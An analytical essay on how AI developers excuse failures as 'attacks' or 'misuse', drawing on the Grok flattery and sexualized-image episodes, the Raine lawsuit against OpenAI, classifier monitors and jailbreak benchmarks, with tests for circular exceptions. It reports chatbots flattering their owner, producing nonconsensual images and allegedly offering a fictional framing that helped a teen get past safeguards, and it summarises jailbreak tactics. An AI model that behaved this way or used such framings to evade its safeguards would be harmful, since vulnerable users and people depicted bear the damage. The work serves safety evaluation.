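In November 2025, users of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it ranked Musk above almost anyone they compared him with. It said he was fitter overall than the basketball player LeBron James and picked him over Peyton Manning as a quarterback. Musk responded on his social network, X, that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me".

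This kind of flattery is a failure of accuracy more than of safety, but the explanation has the form of an exception clause. It implies that Grok gives sensible answers about Musk unless somebody manipulates it.

Reporters noted that many of the questions were plain. A question about whether Musk or James was fitter contains no role-play, cipher or request for flattery. It also wouldn't be a jailbreak prompt under the definition by Xu and colleagues, since there is no harmful request behind it that Grok would normally refuse. The best evidence that the question was manipulative is Grok's ridiculous answer.

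Other questions are harder to classify. Once the answers had become a joke, some users competed to get Grok to make the silliest claims about Musk they could. They were deliberately trying to make it misbehave, which fits the everyday meaning of an adversarial attack, so Musk's explanation may have been right about some of the answers people shared. But he did not say which ones, and he gave no rule for identifying them.

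Business Insider put the same questions to other chatbots. This comparison is useful because it doesn't rely on Grok's answers to decide what was wrong with the question. If the wording were manipulative in itself, one might expect it to sway other chatbots too. The comparison isn't conclusive, since a technique that works on one model may fail on another. A second useful test would be to keep the question and change the name. If Grok praises Musk extravagantly but gives a sober answer about some other businessman, the question's wording probably isn't manipulating it.

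### Sexualized images and "adversarial hacking"

Around the start of 2026, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Typically they replied publicly to a picture of a woman and told Grok to put her in a bikini. That January, Musk wrote that when people ask Grok for images, it "will refuse to produce anything illegal". He added that there may be times when "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts does something unexpected", and that the company would then fix the bug immediately.

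This is a prediction about what Grok will do, with an exception. Whether anyone could recognize "adversarial hacking" without looking at the image depends on the prompts people typed.

Reuters reviewed public requests to Grok over ten minutes on January 2. It found 102 attempts to have Grok edit photographs to show people in bikinis, and Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases. These figures are informative because Reuters counted requests as well as images. Someone who sorted the 102 requests without seeing the results would have no reason to call those 21 hacking and the others ordinary.

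The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days (roughly 190 a minute), including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

The estimate alone doesn't refute Musk's statement. He promised that Grok would refuse illegal requests, and many sexualized images are legal, depending on who is in them and where the user lives. The group also classified images rather than prompts, so its figures can't show how many users typed a plain request. But if hacking accounted for most of these images, hacking was one of the main things people did with Grok, and "unexpected" was the wrong word for the result.

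Reuters ran its own test after X announced new restrictions. Nine reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and their colleagues and asked it to turn them into sexualized images, telling it that the person in the picture had not consented. Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round later in January.

The reporters were attacking Grok in the sense that they deliberately gave it an opportunity to misbehave to see whether it would. But they didn't use an attacker's technique, because they disguised nothing. Telling a system that the person in the photograph objects makes it easier for the system to recognize that it should refuse. The reporters also only typed requests, whereas "hacking" suggests access that ordinary users lack, a point on which OpenAI and The New York Times have also disagreed.

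If intention alone is enough for the exception to apply, as a defender of Musk's statement could argue, the exception would cover everyone who deliberately asks Grok for a forbidden image, and those are the people whose requests Grok is supposed to refuse. The promise would then apply only to users who ask for illegal images by accident, and there can't be many of them. An exception based on intention removes nearly all the cases that a claim about refusing harmful requests is about, though it can work for a claim about everyday questions, where most people mean no harm.

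### "Misuse" in the Raine case

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at the age of 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied liability in November. It argued in a court filing that, to the extent that anything could be called a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (Yang, 2025, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, NBC News).

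The filing made a separate argument about causes. It said that Adam Raine had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both claims could be true whether or not he misused ChatGPT.

To support the charge of misuse, OpenAI cited rules in its terms of use. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* lists three: minors need a parent's permission, nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and nobody may bypass its safety measures. Some of these rules are much easier than others to apply without knowing what happened.

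A birth certificate and a question to the parents would easily show whether a user is under 18 and has permission, without anyone reading ChatGPT's answers. An exception for minors without permission is therefore definite. It is also large, because it covers every teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework without asking a parent, including those who come to no harm. The parents' *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16. If so, during the conversations OpenAI's own system already had half the information it needed to apply the rule.

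But an exception should also be relevant to the failure it excuses. The lack of a parent's consent may matter a great deal to who is legally responsible, but, a little like the date that the runner Jones blamed, it had no obvious effect on what the model wrote.

The rule against using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm names the harm itself. If "use for self-harm" means use that ended in self-harm, only the outcome can show that a user broke the rule, but if it means conversations about self-harm, these can be recognized in advance. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence. A program that scored only the user's messages could sort conversations this way without knowing ChatGPT's answers.

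That would make the exception independent, but it would also remove every conversation in which somebody talks about wanting to die, including those in which ChatGPT responds well. OpenAI cites the more than 100 times that ChatGPT told Adam to seek help, and those messages came from the same conversations. A developer making a safety claim can include or exclude such conversations, but it can't count the referrals as successes and set aside the harmful answers as misuse.

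The third rule also uses the word "bypass", but OpenAI's filing seems to rely on a weaker version, that Adam tried to get around the safeguards. His parents say he could easily get past the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was "building a character". An observer who saw only that message could recognize it as a fictional framing, a familiar jailbreak technique, but would have to classify honest novelists the same way, since they would give the same explanation.

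The family disputes who introduced the fictional framing. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT had just offered to help if Adam was asking for a piece of writing, and that this taught him how to get around its safeguards. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said it was amazing that OpenAI would accuse Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT in "the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) replied that the original complaint had quoted selectively from the chats, and said that the company had given the court the full transcripts. The transcripts should show whether Adam or ChatGPT first mentioned fiction. This can be checked without knowing the outcome, so the charge of misuse can be tested on this point.

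"Unforeseeable" is the weakest word in OpenAI's list. OpenAI forbids people to use its product for self-harm, so it evidently foresaw that some of them might. The *First Amended Complaint* adds that OpenAI had given its models instructions for conversations about suicide well before Adam's death, and calls the death "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case". But lawyers often list alternative grounds to avoid losing any of them, and the "and/or" means that OpenAI need not prove every item.

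The case has moved slowly since then. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate it with 11 others (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the petition and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a judge took charge of them. In August that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

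By December 1 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that a central legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The court had apparently not yet decided whether Adam Raine's use was misuse.

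### Responsibility and prediction

OpenAI could object that this misreads its filing. A defendant who says "misuse" is arguing about who should be held responsible for something that has already happened, so it doesn't matter that the word can't be used to predict how ChatGPT will answer the next user. Courts nearly always look at conduct after the harm, because without harm there would usually be no case.

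This defense is good but limited. If a drunk driver crashes a car into a wall, the manufacturer may reasonably blame the driver. This isn't circular, because a blood test can show that the driver was drunk. The judgment comes after the crash but isn't based on the crash alone. Similarly, a court could find that a user had misused a chatbot based on the user's messages, the terms of use and the on-screen warnings.

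The defense fails when someone uses a finding of blame to change the safety record. The drunk driver's crash still belongs in the statistics on how well the car protects its occupants. If the manufacturer deleted every crash in which a driver was at fault and then advertised how rarely its cars hurt anyone, it would be using a judgment about responsibility as an exception to a claim about performance. Buyers would want those crashes counted, because some buyers will ride with bad drivers.

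OpenAI's filing contains both kinds of statement. OpenAI blamed misuse, but it also defended the release of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, by saying it had passed thorough mental health testing, as Yang reported. That is a claim about how the model behaves with people in distress, and Adam's conversations are evidence about it regardless of who was to blame for his death. Months before the filing, OpenAI had also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This is also a claim about the model, and it would still be true if a court found every user in those conversations at fault.

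The defense doesn't apply to Musk's statements about Grok. "It will refuse to produce anything illegal" is about the future, and nobody was asking him to assign blame for a particular image. A listener would take "adversarial hacking" as information about when to expect failures.

A company that says "misuse" only to assign responsibility can still accept that the model will probably fail again when another user types something similar, and can count that failure too. If the company resists this conclusion because the first failure was "only misuse", it has started to use the word as a prediction.

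### Misuse that a developer should expect

Under the European Union's AI Act, misuse can fall within a developer's responsibility. Providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk must assess the dangers that arise in both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

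Both parts of the definition can be applied without knowing how the system responded in the case at hand. The provider's documents show whether a use departs from the intended purpose. Evidence about whether people could be expected to use the system that way comes from how they use similar products, what earlier users have complained about, and which uses the provider has thought it necessary to forbid. A developer could voluntarily adopt the same distinction and promise that a model is safe in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The exception would then cover only misuse that nobody could reasonably have expected.

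A user's request to "skip the warnings" would not release a developer from this promise, because people in a hurry are foreseeable. Requests to put a stranger in a bikini were also foreseeable, at the latest once X users were making about ten of them a minute. OpenAI's own rules are evidence that a distressed teenager confiding in a chatbot is foreseeable too. It is hard to see why asking whether Musk is fitter than LeBron James should count as misuse at all.

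The word "reasonably" makes the criterion vague, so there will be borderline cases. People who know the outcome also tend to think they would have foreseen it. This bias works against the developer, whereas a circular exception works in its favor, but both let the outcome affect the definition. The remedy is for the developer to write down, before release, the misuse it expects, and for someone else to check whether the list is too short. Failing to think of a misuse doesn't excuse the developer from listing it, because the Act's test is what one could reasonably foresee, not what the provider actually foresaw.

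The Act's duty to assess foreseeable misuse applies only to high-risk systems, and a general chatbot isn't automatically one. A court in San Francisco will decide the Raine case under other law.

Under the Act, foreseeability concerns what people do, not how the system responds. When Musk wrote that hacking might make Grok do "something unexpected", he was describing the output. Developers will often find a harmful answer unexpected, since they would presumably have tried to prevent one they expected. If they should have expected the request, a surprising answer to it is an ordinary failure.

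## When a class of inputs found through failures can still predict

Developers can't foresee every kind of request that will cause trouble, and they often learn of one only when a model fails on it. A class of inputs found this way needn't be circular, as long as developers fix its definition and then apply it to new cases. Psychologists debated much the same point about a law of rewards in the 1940s.

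### The Martian and the sunflower seeds

According to the law of effect, roughly, an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action if a reward follows it. Psychologists call such a reward a reinforcer, and some define a reinforcer as anything that strengthens the behavior before it. Under that definition, the law seems to mean only that behavior gets stronger when it is followed by something that strengthens it. In 1947 the psychologist Leo Postman warned that a critic could reword one well-known definition of rewards as "The animal does what it does because it does it".

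Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, answered with a story about a Martian scientist who knows nothing about rewards. The Martian watches a rat run through a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left about as often as right, but after many runs it nearly always turns right. Turning right twists the rat's body and brings it closer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus. It also leads the rat to a knotty wooden box containing a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these things with other rats and finds that only the seeds matter, and that they matter much less to a rat that has just eaten.

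Slightly simplified, the argument then goes like this:

1. Sunflower seeds strengthen right turns in the maze.
2. The Martian defines a reinforcer as anything that strengthens at least one action.
3. Sunflower seeds are therefore a reinforcer.
4. The Martian predicts that the seeds will also strengthen other actions that rats can learn, such as pressing a lever, pulling a chain or rolling a marble.

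The prediction in step 4 can be false, unlike the definition in step 2. Meehl calls the general version of this prediction, that every reinforcer works on every action the animal can learn, the "Weak Law of Effect". Even step 1 is a factual claim, which results from the next few rats might refute. So a new case is enough for a test, although a new kind of case is a harder test.

The Weak Law has an exception clause of its own, because it covers only actions that the animal can learn. If rewarding a rat with seeds failed to teach it some trick, a psychologist could save the law by deciding that rats can't learn the trick. Meehl prevents this by defining an action as learnable if experience of any sort has strengthened it, a definition that doesn't mention reinforcers. He doubts that anyone could train a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box. He can't call this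 unlearnable, since cats can learn to carry things. Instead, he blames the cat's strong tendency to eat the liver. There is plenty of other evidence for that tendency, as Pietroski and Rey would later require.

Meehl argues that the law is useful even though psychologists first identify reinforcers by seeing whether they strengthen an action. Psychologists don't have to start again with every animal and every action, because after enough experiments they can describe the class physically, and anyone can apply that description before the next experiment. For example, they can predict that any harmless substance containing sugar will be a reinforcer for animals from rats to humans, including substances that nobody has tried.

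This defense works for the Weak Law, but Meehl admits he has more trouble defending a stronger law, that all learning requires a reinforcer. He doesn't specify how much reinforcement is needed or when, so he concedes that an experiment to refute the strong law would be difficult to design. He also remarks that if food failed to strengthen some behavior, a psychologist would hardly ever suspect the food, and would look for a fault elsewhere in the experiment. That is sensible after thousands of successes with food, but it becomes an excuse if the psychologist never checks whether the suspected fault was there.

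### Photographs that fooled a classifier

Researchers have deliberately collected images that classifiers get wrong. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) looked for ordinary, unaltered photographs of this kind. They chose 200 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures used to train many classifiers. They then downloaded new photographs in these categories from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier.

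They deleted a photograph if either version recognized the object in any of ten crops or gave the right label more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same mistake could appear, such as confusing a Persian cat with a lynx, and picked clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the classifier step and 80 were included in the final set, ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 photographs in total.

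The two ResNet-50s used for filtering would score 0% on ImageNet-A. That score is uninformative because Hendrycks and colleagues removed every image those two got right. It doesn't show that the models were bad at recognizing dragonflies, since the filter removed about 89% of the dragonfly pictures.

The scores of other classifiers are real findings, because the photographs might have exposed only quirks of those two networks and given others no trouble. A new ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch got only 2.17% right, and DenseNet-121, which has a different design, did no better. Classifiers usually get at least 90% on ordinary pictures from the same categories. The graduate students who worked on the project could label about 90% of the photographs, so the task wasn't impossible.

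These scores are out of date. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6% for its largest model, which learned from 5.4 billion captioned images, and just over 90% for several competitors.

| Classifier | Helped choose the photographs? | Score on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| The two filtering ResNet-50s | yes | 0%, by construction |
| A newly trained ResNet-50 | no | 2.17% |
| DenseNet-121 | no | 2.16% |
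| ResNet-152 | no | 6.05% |
| DeiT-base | no | 28.2% |
| PEcore G (April 2025) | no | 92.6% |

This progress is visible only because the set of photographs stayed the same. If each developer had instead tested its classifier on the photographs that classifier got wrong, every score would have been 0% every year.

A frozen class can still become a poor predictor of failure. When Hendrycks and colleagues made their set of photographs, it was a good prediction that a new classifier would fail on most of them, but by 2025 this was false of the best models. A developer who excludes a class of inputs because an old model failed on them should therefore check whether the new model still needs the exception, since an unnecessary exception weakens the claim.

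Freezing a set of failures also doesn't guarantee that they have a common cause. The same two networks had misclassified the photographs in ImageNet-A, but when Hendrycks and colleagues trained their new ResNet-50 further on 80% of them, it still got less than 2% of the rest right. A model's past failures may likewise be a poor guide to its next ones, so a developer has to test whether a class drawn from them predicts new failures.

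### The inputs a classifier gets right

Researchers often expect a classifier to do well on inputs like those it learned from and badly on others, which they call "out of distribution". A developer could claim that the classifier is reliable except on out-of-distribution inputs, but it is difficult to say which inputs those are.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier that labels small pictures of animals and vehicles. It was right on 93.7% of its original test images. Brightening the images in three steps reduced its accuracy to 80.4%, then 55.2% and finally 37.9%. It isn't clear at which step the images left the distribution. Guérin and colleagues mention one way to decide, which is to call a set of images out of distribution if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. This rule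 is unambiguous, but it would make the developer's exception circular, because a classifier would be accurate on every set inside the distribution by definition.

They prefer to speak openly about what the classifier gets right. Let f be the classifier, let X be all possible inputs, and let Ω(x) be the correct answer for input x. The scope of f is

D_f = {x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

The scope D_f is the set of inputs on which f is correct, so "f is correct on every input in D_f" is a tautology, like "safe except where it is unsafe".

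Guérin and colleagues use D_f to define the task of a monitor, a program that rejects doubtful inputs before anyone relies on the classifier's answer, and not to make such a claim. A perfect monitor would accept exactly the inputs in D_f. Averly and Chao's *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* sets up the same task for each classifier separately. It labels an input x with z = +1 if the classifier f classifies it correctly and z = −1 if it doesn't. The monitor isn't given z. It computes a score g(x, f) from the input and the classifier, and accepts the input if the score is above a threshold τ.

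Unlike the tautology, the claim "f is correct on every input that monitor m accepts" can be false, because the monitor accepts or rejects each input before anyone checks the answer. Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs and gets 90 right. Its accuracy on those 90, the photographs in its scope, is necessarily 100%. The monitor accepts 85 photographs, of which the classifier labeled 82 correctly and 3 incorrectly. The claim about accepted inputs is therefore false, and the error rate among them is about 3.5%. The monitor also rejects 8 photographs that the classifier labeled correctly, so anyone who wanted those labels has to do without them.

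Many monitors use the classifier's own confidence, which is part of its output, so they don't strictly supply an independent criterion. The claim still isn't circular, because the monitor flags inputs without access to the correct answer. It is simplest to treat the classifier and the monitor as one system that sometimes declines to answer. The developer then has to report how often it declines, because a monitor that rejected every input would never let an error through.

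### What monitors detect

Many researchers test monitors by how well they separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, hoping that this will also catch the classifier's errors. Guérin and colleagues checked how far this is true. They paired each of three collections of ordinary images with nine sets that researchers commonly treat as out of distribution. Three of the nine contained new kinds of objects, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images that an attack program had changed to cause mistakes. With two classifier designs, this made 54 tests.

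They first simulated a monitor that always correctly identifies whether an image comes from the classifier's training distribution, which was easy because they knew where each image came from. Even this monitor missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most of the tests with new kinds of objects, and a larger share in the tests with altered or attacked images. The errors it missed were on familiar images, which it had to accept. It also rejected many altered images that the classifier had labeled correctly.

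The claim "reliable except out of distribution" can thus be false even if everyone agrees on the distribution and sorts every image correctly. This makes the claim testable, but it also means that a developer who has already made it may be wrong.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, and the results depended on what they measured. One called Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of the classifier's errors, but it had no such clear lead in catching out-of-distribution images. A buyer who wants to avoid wrong answers could therefore choose the wrong monitor by relying on the usual out-of-distribution scores.

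Outside-the-Box also offers an example of learning from failures. It draws boundaries around the classifier's internal representations of its training images and rejects inputs whose representations fall outside them. One of the classifiers had mislabeled 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers that stretched the boundaries. When Guérin and colleagues removed such images before drawing the boundaries, a simple version of the monitor caught 77% of the errors on average, up from 75%, and was nearly as precise as before. The improvement is modest, but it isn't circular, because they used known errors to set the boundaries and then counted errors on other images.

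Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that common detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Some measure how far the classifier's internal features for an image are from those of its training images. Others measure how unsure the classifier is about which label to choose. But a classifier trained only to tell cars from trucks doesn't need to learn what makes a dog different from both, so it might confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars.

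Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector based on distance between features scored 0.537 at separating the dogs from the familiar images, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. They also tested uncertainty-based detectors with 14 larger classifiers. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, these detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. They often assigned high uncertainty to familiar photographs that showed several objects, for which more than one label was right.

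Whether uncertainty is the right thing to measure depends partly on the purpose. Averly and Chao found that one of the simplest detectors, which uses only the classifier's confidence in its top label, was often better than more advanced methods at catching errors on familiar kinds of objects, but that the best detector for those errors wasn't always the best for new kinds of objects. An uncertain classifier is more likely to be wrong, so uncertainty can be a good warning of error even when it is a poor sign of unfamiliarity. This helps little in the case of the dog, because labeling it "truck" is an error as well as a response to an unfamiliar animal.

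A developer who relies on such a detector should therefore name it in the claim. "Reliable on inputs that this detector accepts at this threshold" is less elegant than "reliable except out of distribution", but a buyer can test it. A developer who makes the second claim will be tempted to call a dog that the model confidently mislabeled "out of distribution" after the fact, even though the detector accepted it.

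### From failures in March to a rule for April

Let F be the set of inputs on which a model fails. "The model is safe on every input outside F" is the same tautology again, but "most prompts with feature R are in F" can be false, because anyone can identify the prompts with feature R first and then test whether the model fails on them. Researchers can therefore try to predict which inputs will belong to a class defined by outcomes, but they cannot legitimately use that class as a condition on a safety claim.

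In a hypothetical example, a developer reviews 10,000 chatbot conversations in March and finds harmful answers in 40 of them. In 30 of those 40, the user had asked the chatbot to leave out warnings. The developer also notices that 22 of the 40 took place in the evening, although only 40% of all conversations did. Either pattern might be a coincidence, since anyone who looks through 40 failures for long enough will find something many of them share.

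On March 31 the developer writes down both features as rules. In April a program applies the rules to 10,000 new conversations, using only the users' messages and the time of day. Reviewers who haven't seen the program's results judge the answers and find 36 harmful ones.

| April conversations | Number | Harmful answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks to leave out warnings | 400 | 24 | 6% |
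| User doesn't ask this | 9,600 | 12 | 0.125% |
| Evening | 4,000 | 15 | 0.375% |
| Other times | 6,000 | 21 | 0.35% |

The rule about evenings has failed, much as the green wall did in Meehl's maze. The rule about warnings has predicted well, since harmful answers were 48 times as common in the conversations it covered. It doesn't matter that this rule came from the March failures, because none of the April answers were used to define it.

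The developer may now use requests to leave out warnings as an exception to a safety claim about future conversations. The exception removes about 4% of conversations from the claim, including many with safe answers (376 of the 400 in April), and a buyer may well decide that a chatbot ought to handle such requests. The 30 failures in March still count against whatever the developer was claiming then.

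The other 12 harmful answers went to users who had not asked the chatbot to leave out warnings. These answers refute the claim that the chatbot is safe except when users make this request. They could still be compatible with a claim that the failure rate is low, provided the developer also states which mix of inputs the rate covers. The developer can't count the 12 as exceptions to the April claim. But if nine of them turn out to involve questions about mixing cleaning products, the developer can write a new rule about such questions and test it in May.

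## Tests that reveal a circular exception

In the example of the April conversations, a program sorted the cases without using the chatbot's answers. Someone who reads "safe except under attack" usually can't tell whether the developer took the same care. Five tests help to find out:

1. Replace the label "attack" with the rule that people actually used to apply it, and read the claim again.
2. Ask whether someone who sees the input, the user's access and any earlier attempts, but not the output, could classify the case.
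3. Look for attacks that the system withstood and for failures without an attack.
4. Have people label a sample of cases without seeing the outputs, and compare their labels with the developer's.
5. Ask whether the system can bring about the exception itself.

An exception that passes one of these tests can fail another, so it is worth running all five.

### Replacing the label with the rule

Suppose a developer claims "our chatbot is safe except when it is attacked" and shows a buyer ten recent cases labeled "attack". The buyer asks the reviewers how they chose the label. They explain that they read each harmful answer and call the case an attack if the user's request seems unusual. Replacing the label with this rule turns the claim into "our chatbot is safe except when it gives a harmful answer to a request that our reviewers find unusual". A harmful answer to a request that the reviewers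 find ordinary would still refute this claim, so it isn't quite empty. But the exception covers only failures, and the reviewers decide what is unusual after they have seen the harm.

The buyer needs to know the rule people apply in practice, which may be better or worse than the official wording. Maple and colleagues describe a jailbreak as a prompt "crafted to bypass those safeguards", but they counted altered prompts as attacks even when the safeguards held. A company might have the opposite problem if its written definition is careful but busy staff use the label only when the safeguards fail. Replacing the label with its definition won't reveal this if staff just recite the official wording.

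### Hiding the output

One test is to ask someone who hasn't seen the conversation to classify the case without the model's answer. They get the user's messages, a note of what the user could see or change, and any earlier attempts at the same request. If they can tell from this whether the case belongs to the exception class, the developer has an independent criterion, but if they need to know what the model said, the exception is circular.

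The file must include more than the last prompt, which may not show the attack. Someone might send 400 versions of a forbidden question and get a harmful answer to one that looks no stranger than the rest. Someone else might retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing, then ask the question in plain English. Earlier refusals can stay because they are outputs on earlier cases. Whoever prepares the file should remove later messages, because one like "thanks, that worked" reveals the outcome.

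Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, assembled 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and labeled each one as either using an evasion tactic, such as role-play or encoding, or being a plain harmful request. These labels can be checked without seeing a model's answer. But the collection counts plain harmful requests as jailbreaks too, so an exception for "jailbreaks" in this sense would cover every harmful request. An exception can therefore be defined independently of the model's answer and still be far too wide.

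The test also shows only that people could classify cases without the output. It can't show that the developer's reviewers did.

### Attacks that failed and failures without attacks

If "attack" just means "failure", nobody will find an attack that the system withstood or a failure without an attack. A buyer can ask for examples of both. A developer whose 1,000 recorded attacks all succeeded has probably not recorded the unsuccessful ones.

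Missing examples don't always mean that the exception is circular. A system that really is safe except under attack has no failures without an attack, and a very weak system might fail under every attack. But it would be surprising if a widely used system had never failed without an attack and had never withstood one.

The MLCommons benchmark, which Maple and colleagues published in October 2026, recorded many failures without an attack and many attacks that failed. Eight open-weight models each answered 264 unaltered requests, and 11.08% of the answers were unsafe, or 234 in total. Under attack the rate was 18.65%, so the models withstood about four in five attacks.

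These averages combine subjects with very different results. For violent crime, 1.56% of the answers to unaltered requests were unsafe (3 out of 192), compared with 16.67% under attack. For sexual content, the rates were 20.31% without an attack and 17.67% under attack. The claim "safe except under jailbreak techniques" is therefore nearly true of these models as a group for violent crime, but clearly false for sexual content.

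None of these rates describes ordinary traffic, because every request was hazardous and Maple and colleagues chose the requests partly by how models had answered them. They ran about 12,000 candidates through 12 models and kept only those that at least two models had answered unsafely. They then shortlisted the prompts that most models had handled safely, and two people picked 24 for each of 11 types of hazard. The comparison still isn't circular, because the prompts stayed the same whatever the eight models went on to answer, like the fixed set of photographs in ImageNet-A. But a tester who wrote a new set of hazardous requests could get quite different rates.

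The three models that failed less often under attack were Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether these models recognized the jailbreak techniques and refused, whether they misunderstood the altered prompts, or whether the automated judge misread their answers. If the models only misunderstood the prompts, like system B with its cipher, an upgrade could make them less safe.

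Hong and colleagues found signs of such confusion mainly in small models. They tried 16 attacks on five small open models and six models available to them only through an online service. The small models gave a harmful answer to the plain request and a safe one after the attack in 20.3% of cases, compared with 4.2% for the others. One small model, Ministral-8B, answered 55.2% of plain requests harmfully, but only 24.8% on average after an attack rewrote them. The three models in the MLCommons test were among the larger ones there, so confusion is a less likely explanation for their results, although the two studies used different attacks.

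### What the judge sees

Testing for failures without an attack only works if the judge can recognize a failure. When Maple and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels, it had passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. It must have flagged a smaller share of safe answers across the whole benchmark, because the overall failure rate there was only 18.65%. Still, the benchmark is better evidence that such failures occur than of exactly how many there are.

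An automated judge's verdict can also depend on which prompt it is given. Hong and colleagues saved four batches of about 100 answers from a small model, Qwen3-8B, to one type of jailbreak prompt. They gave each answer to HarmBench, a judge that decides whether an answer carries out a described harmful behavior. When they supplied the jailbreak prompt as the description, HarmBench flagged 83% to 94% of each batch. When they supplied the original harmful request instead, it flagged 3% to 18% of the same answers. Another judge, which was given only the answers, flagged 27% to 61%.

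Hong and colleagues suggest that a judge shown the jailbreak prompt may count the prompt's content against the answer, while a judge shown the original request may miss a harmful answer to a disguised version of it. They didn't have people label these answers, so it isn't clear which judge was most accurate. But the result shows that attack labels and judgments of answers can influence each other, so people who label attacks shouldn't see the answers, and whoever judges the answers shouldn't know which cases count as attacks. A judge often needs some context to understand an answer, and Maple and colleagues gave their judge the original request.

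### Labeling without seeing the outcome

Suppose a chatbot has had 1,000 conversations and given harmful answers in 30 of them. The developer's reviewers read only those 30 and label 28 of them attacks. The developer then reports that, excluding attacks, the chatbot failed in only 2 of 972 conversations.

An auditor removes the chatbot's answers, shuffles the conversations and gives them to labelers who don't know which ones went wrong. The labelers label 120 of them as attacks. The auditor then restores the answers and finds that the chatbot failed in 18 of those 120 conversations and in 12 of the other 880.

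| | Labels after the fact | Blind labels |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 28 | 120 |
| Failures among attacks | 28 (100%) | 18 (15%) |
| Other conversations | 972 | 880 |
| Failures among the others | 2 (0.2%) | 12 (1.4%) |

The failure rate outside attacks is more than six times what the developer reported. At least 10 of the 28 failures that the developer had excused did not look like attacks to people who hadn't seen the answers. The blind labels also show a result in the developer's favor that could not be seen from the original labels: the chatbot withstood 102 of the 120 attacks.

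The auditor could get nearly the same result with less work by mixing the 30 failures with a random 200 of the 970 safe conversations. If the labelers label 21 of those 200 conversations as attacks (10.5%), that suggests about 102 attacks among all 970. The true number could easily be anywhere from 60 to 145, but the failure rate outside attacks would still be between 1.3% and 1.4%.

The developer might object that a failure is evidence of an attack. In this example it is, since 12% of all conversations were attacks but 60% of the failures were. "Attack" would therefore be the better guess for any single failure. But if the developer labeled all 30 failures as attacks, 12 of the labels would be wrong, and those 12 are the failures that count against the claim. After a failure, reviewers can reasonably recheck the prompt for something they missed, such as hidden characters, as long as they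 search the safe conversations for the same thing.

Blind labeling doesn't guarantee a sensible exception. If the developer tells the labelers to treat every blunt request as an attack, the exception won't depend on whether the answers were harmful, but it will be much too wide. Labelers who know the chatbot well may also guess from a prompt how it answered. It helps to have two people label each conversation separately, because frequent disagreement shows that the rule leaves too much to their judgment.

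### Why labels drift after a failure

Even honest reviewers can produce labels like the developer's, because people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988) showed this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The students rated his physician's decision to operate on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

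A bad outcome can be a fair reason to suspect that a decision maker ignored a warning sign. Baron and Hershey removed that reason by telling the students everything relevant that the physician knew, including the odds. Across all the matching cases, the students still rated decisions 0.70 higher on average after a success.

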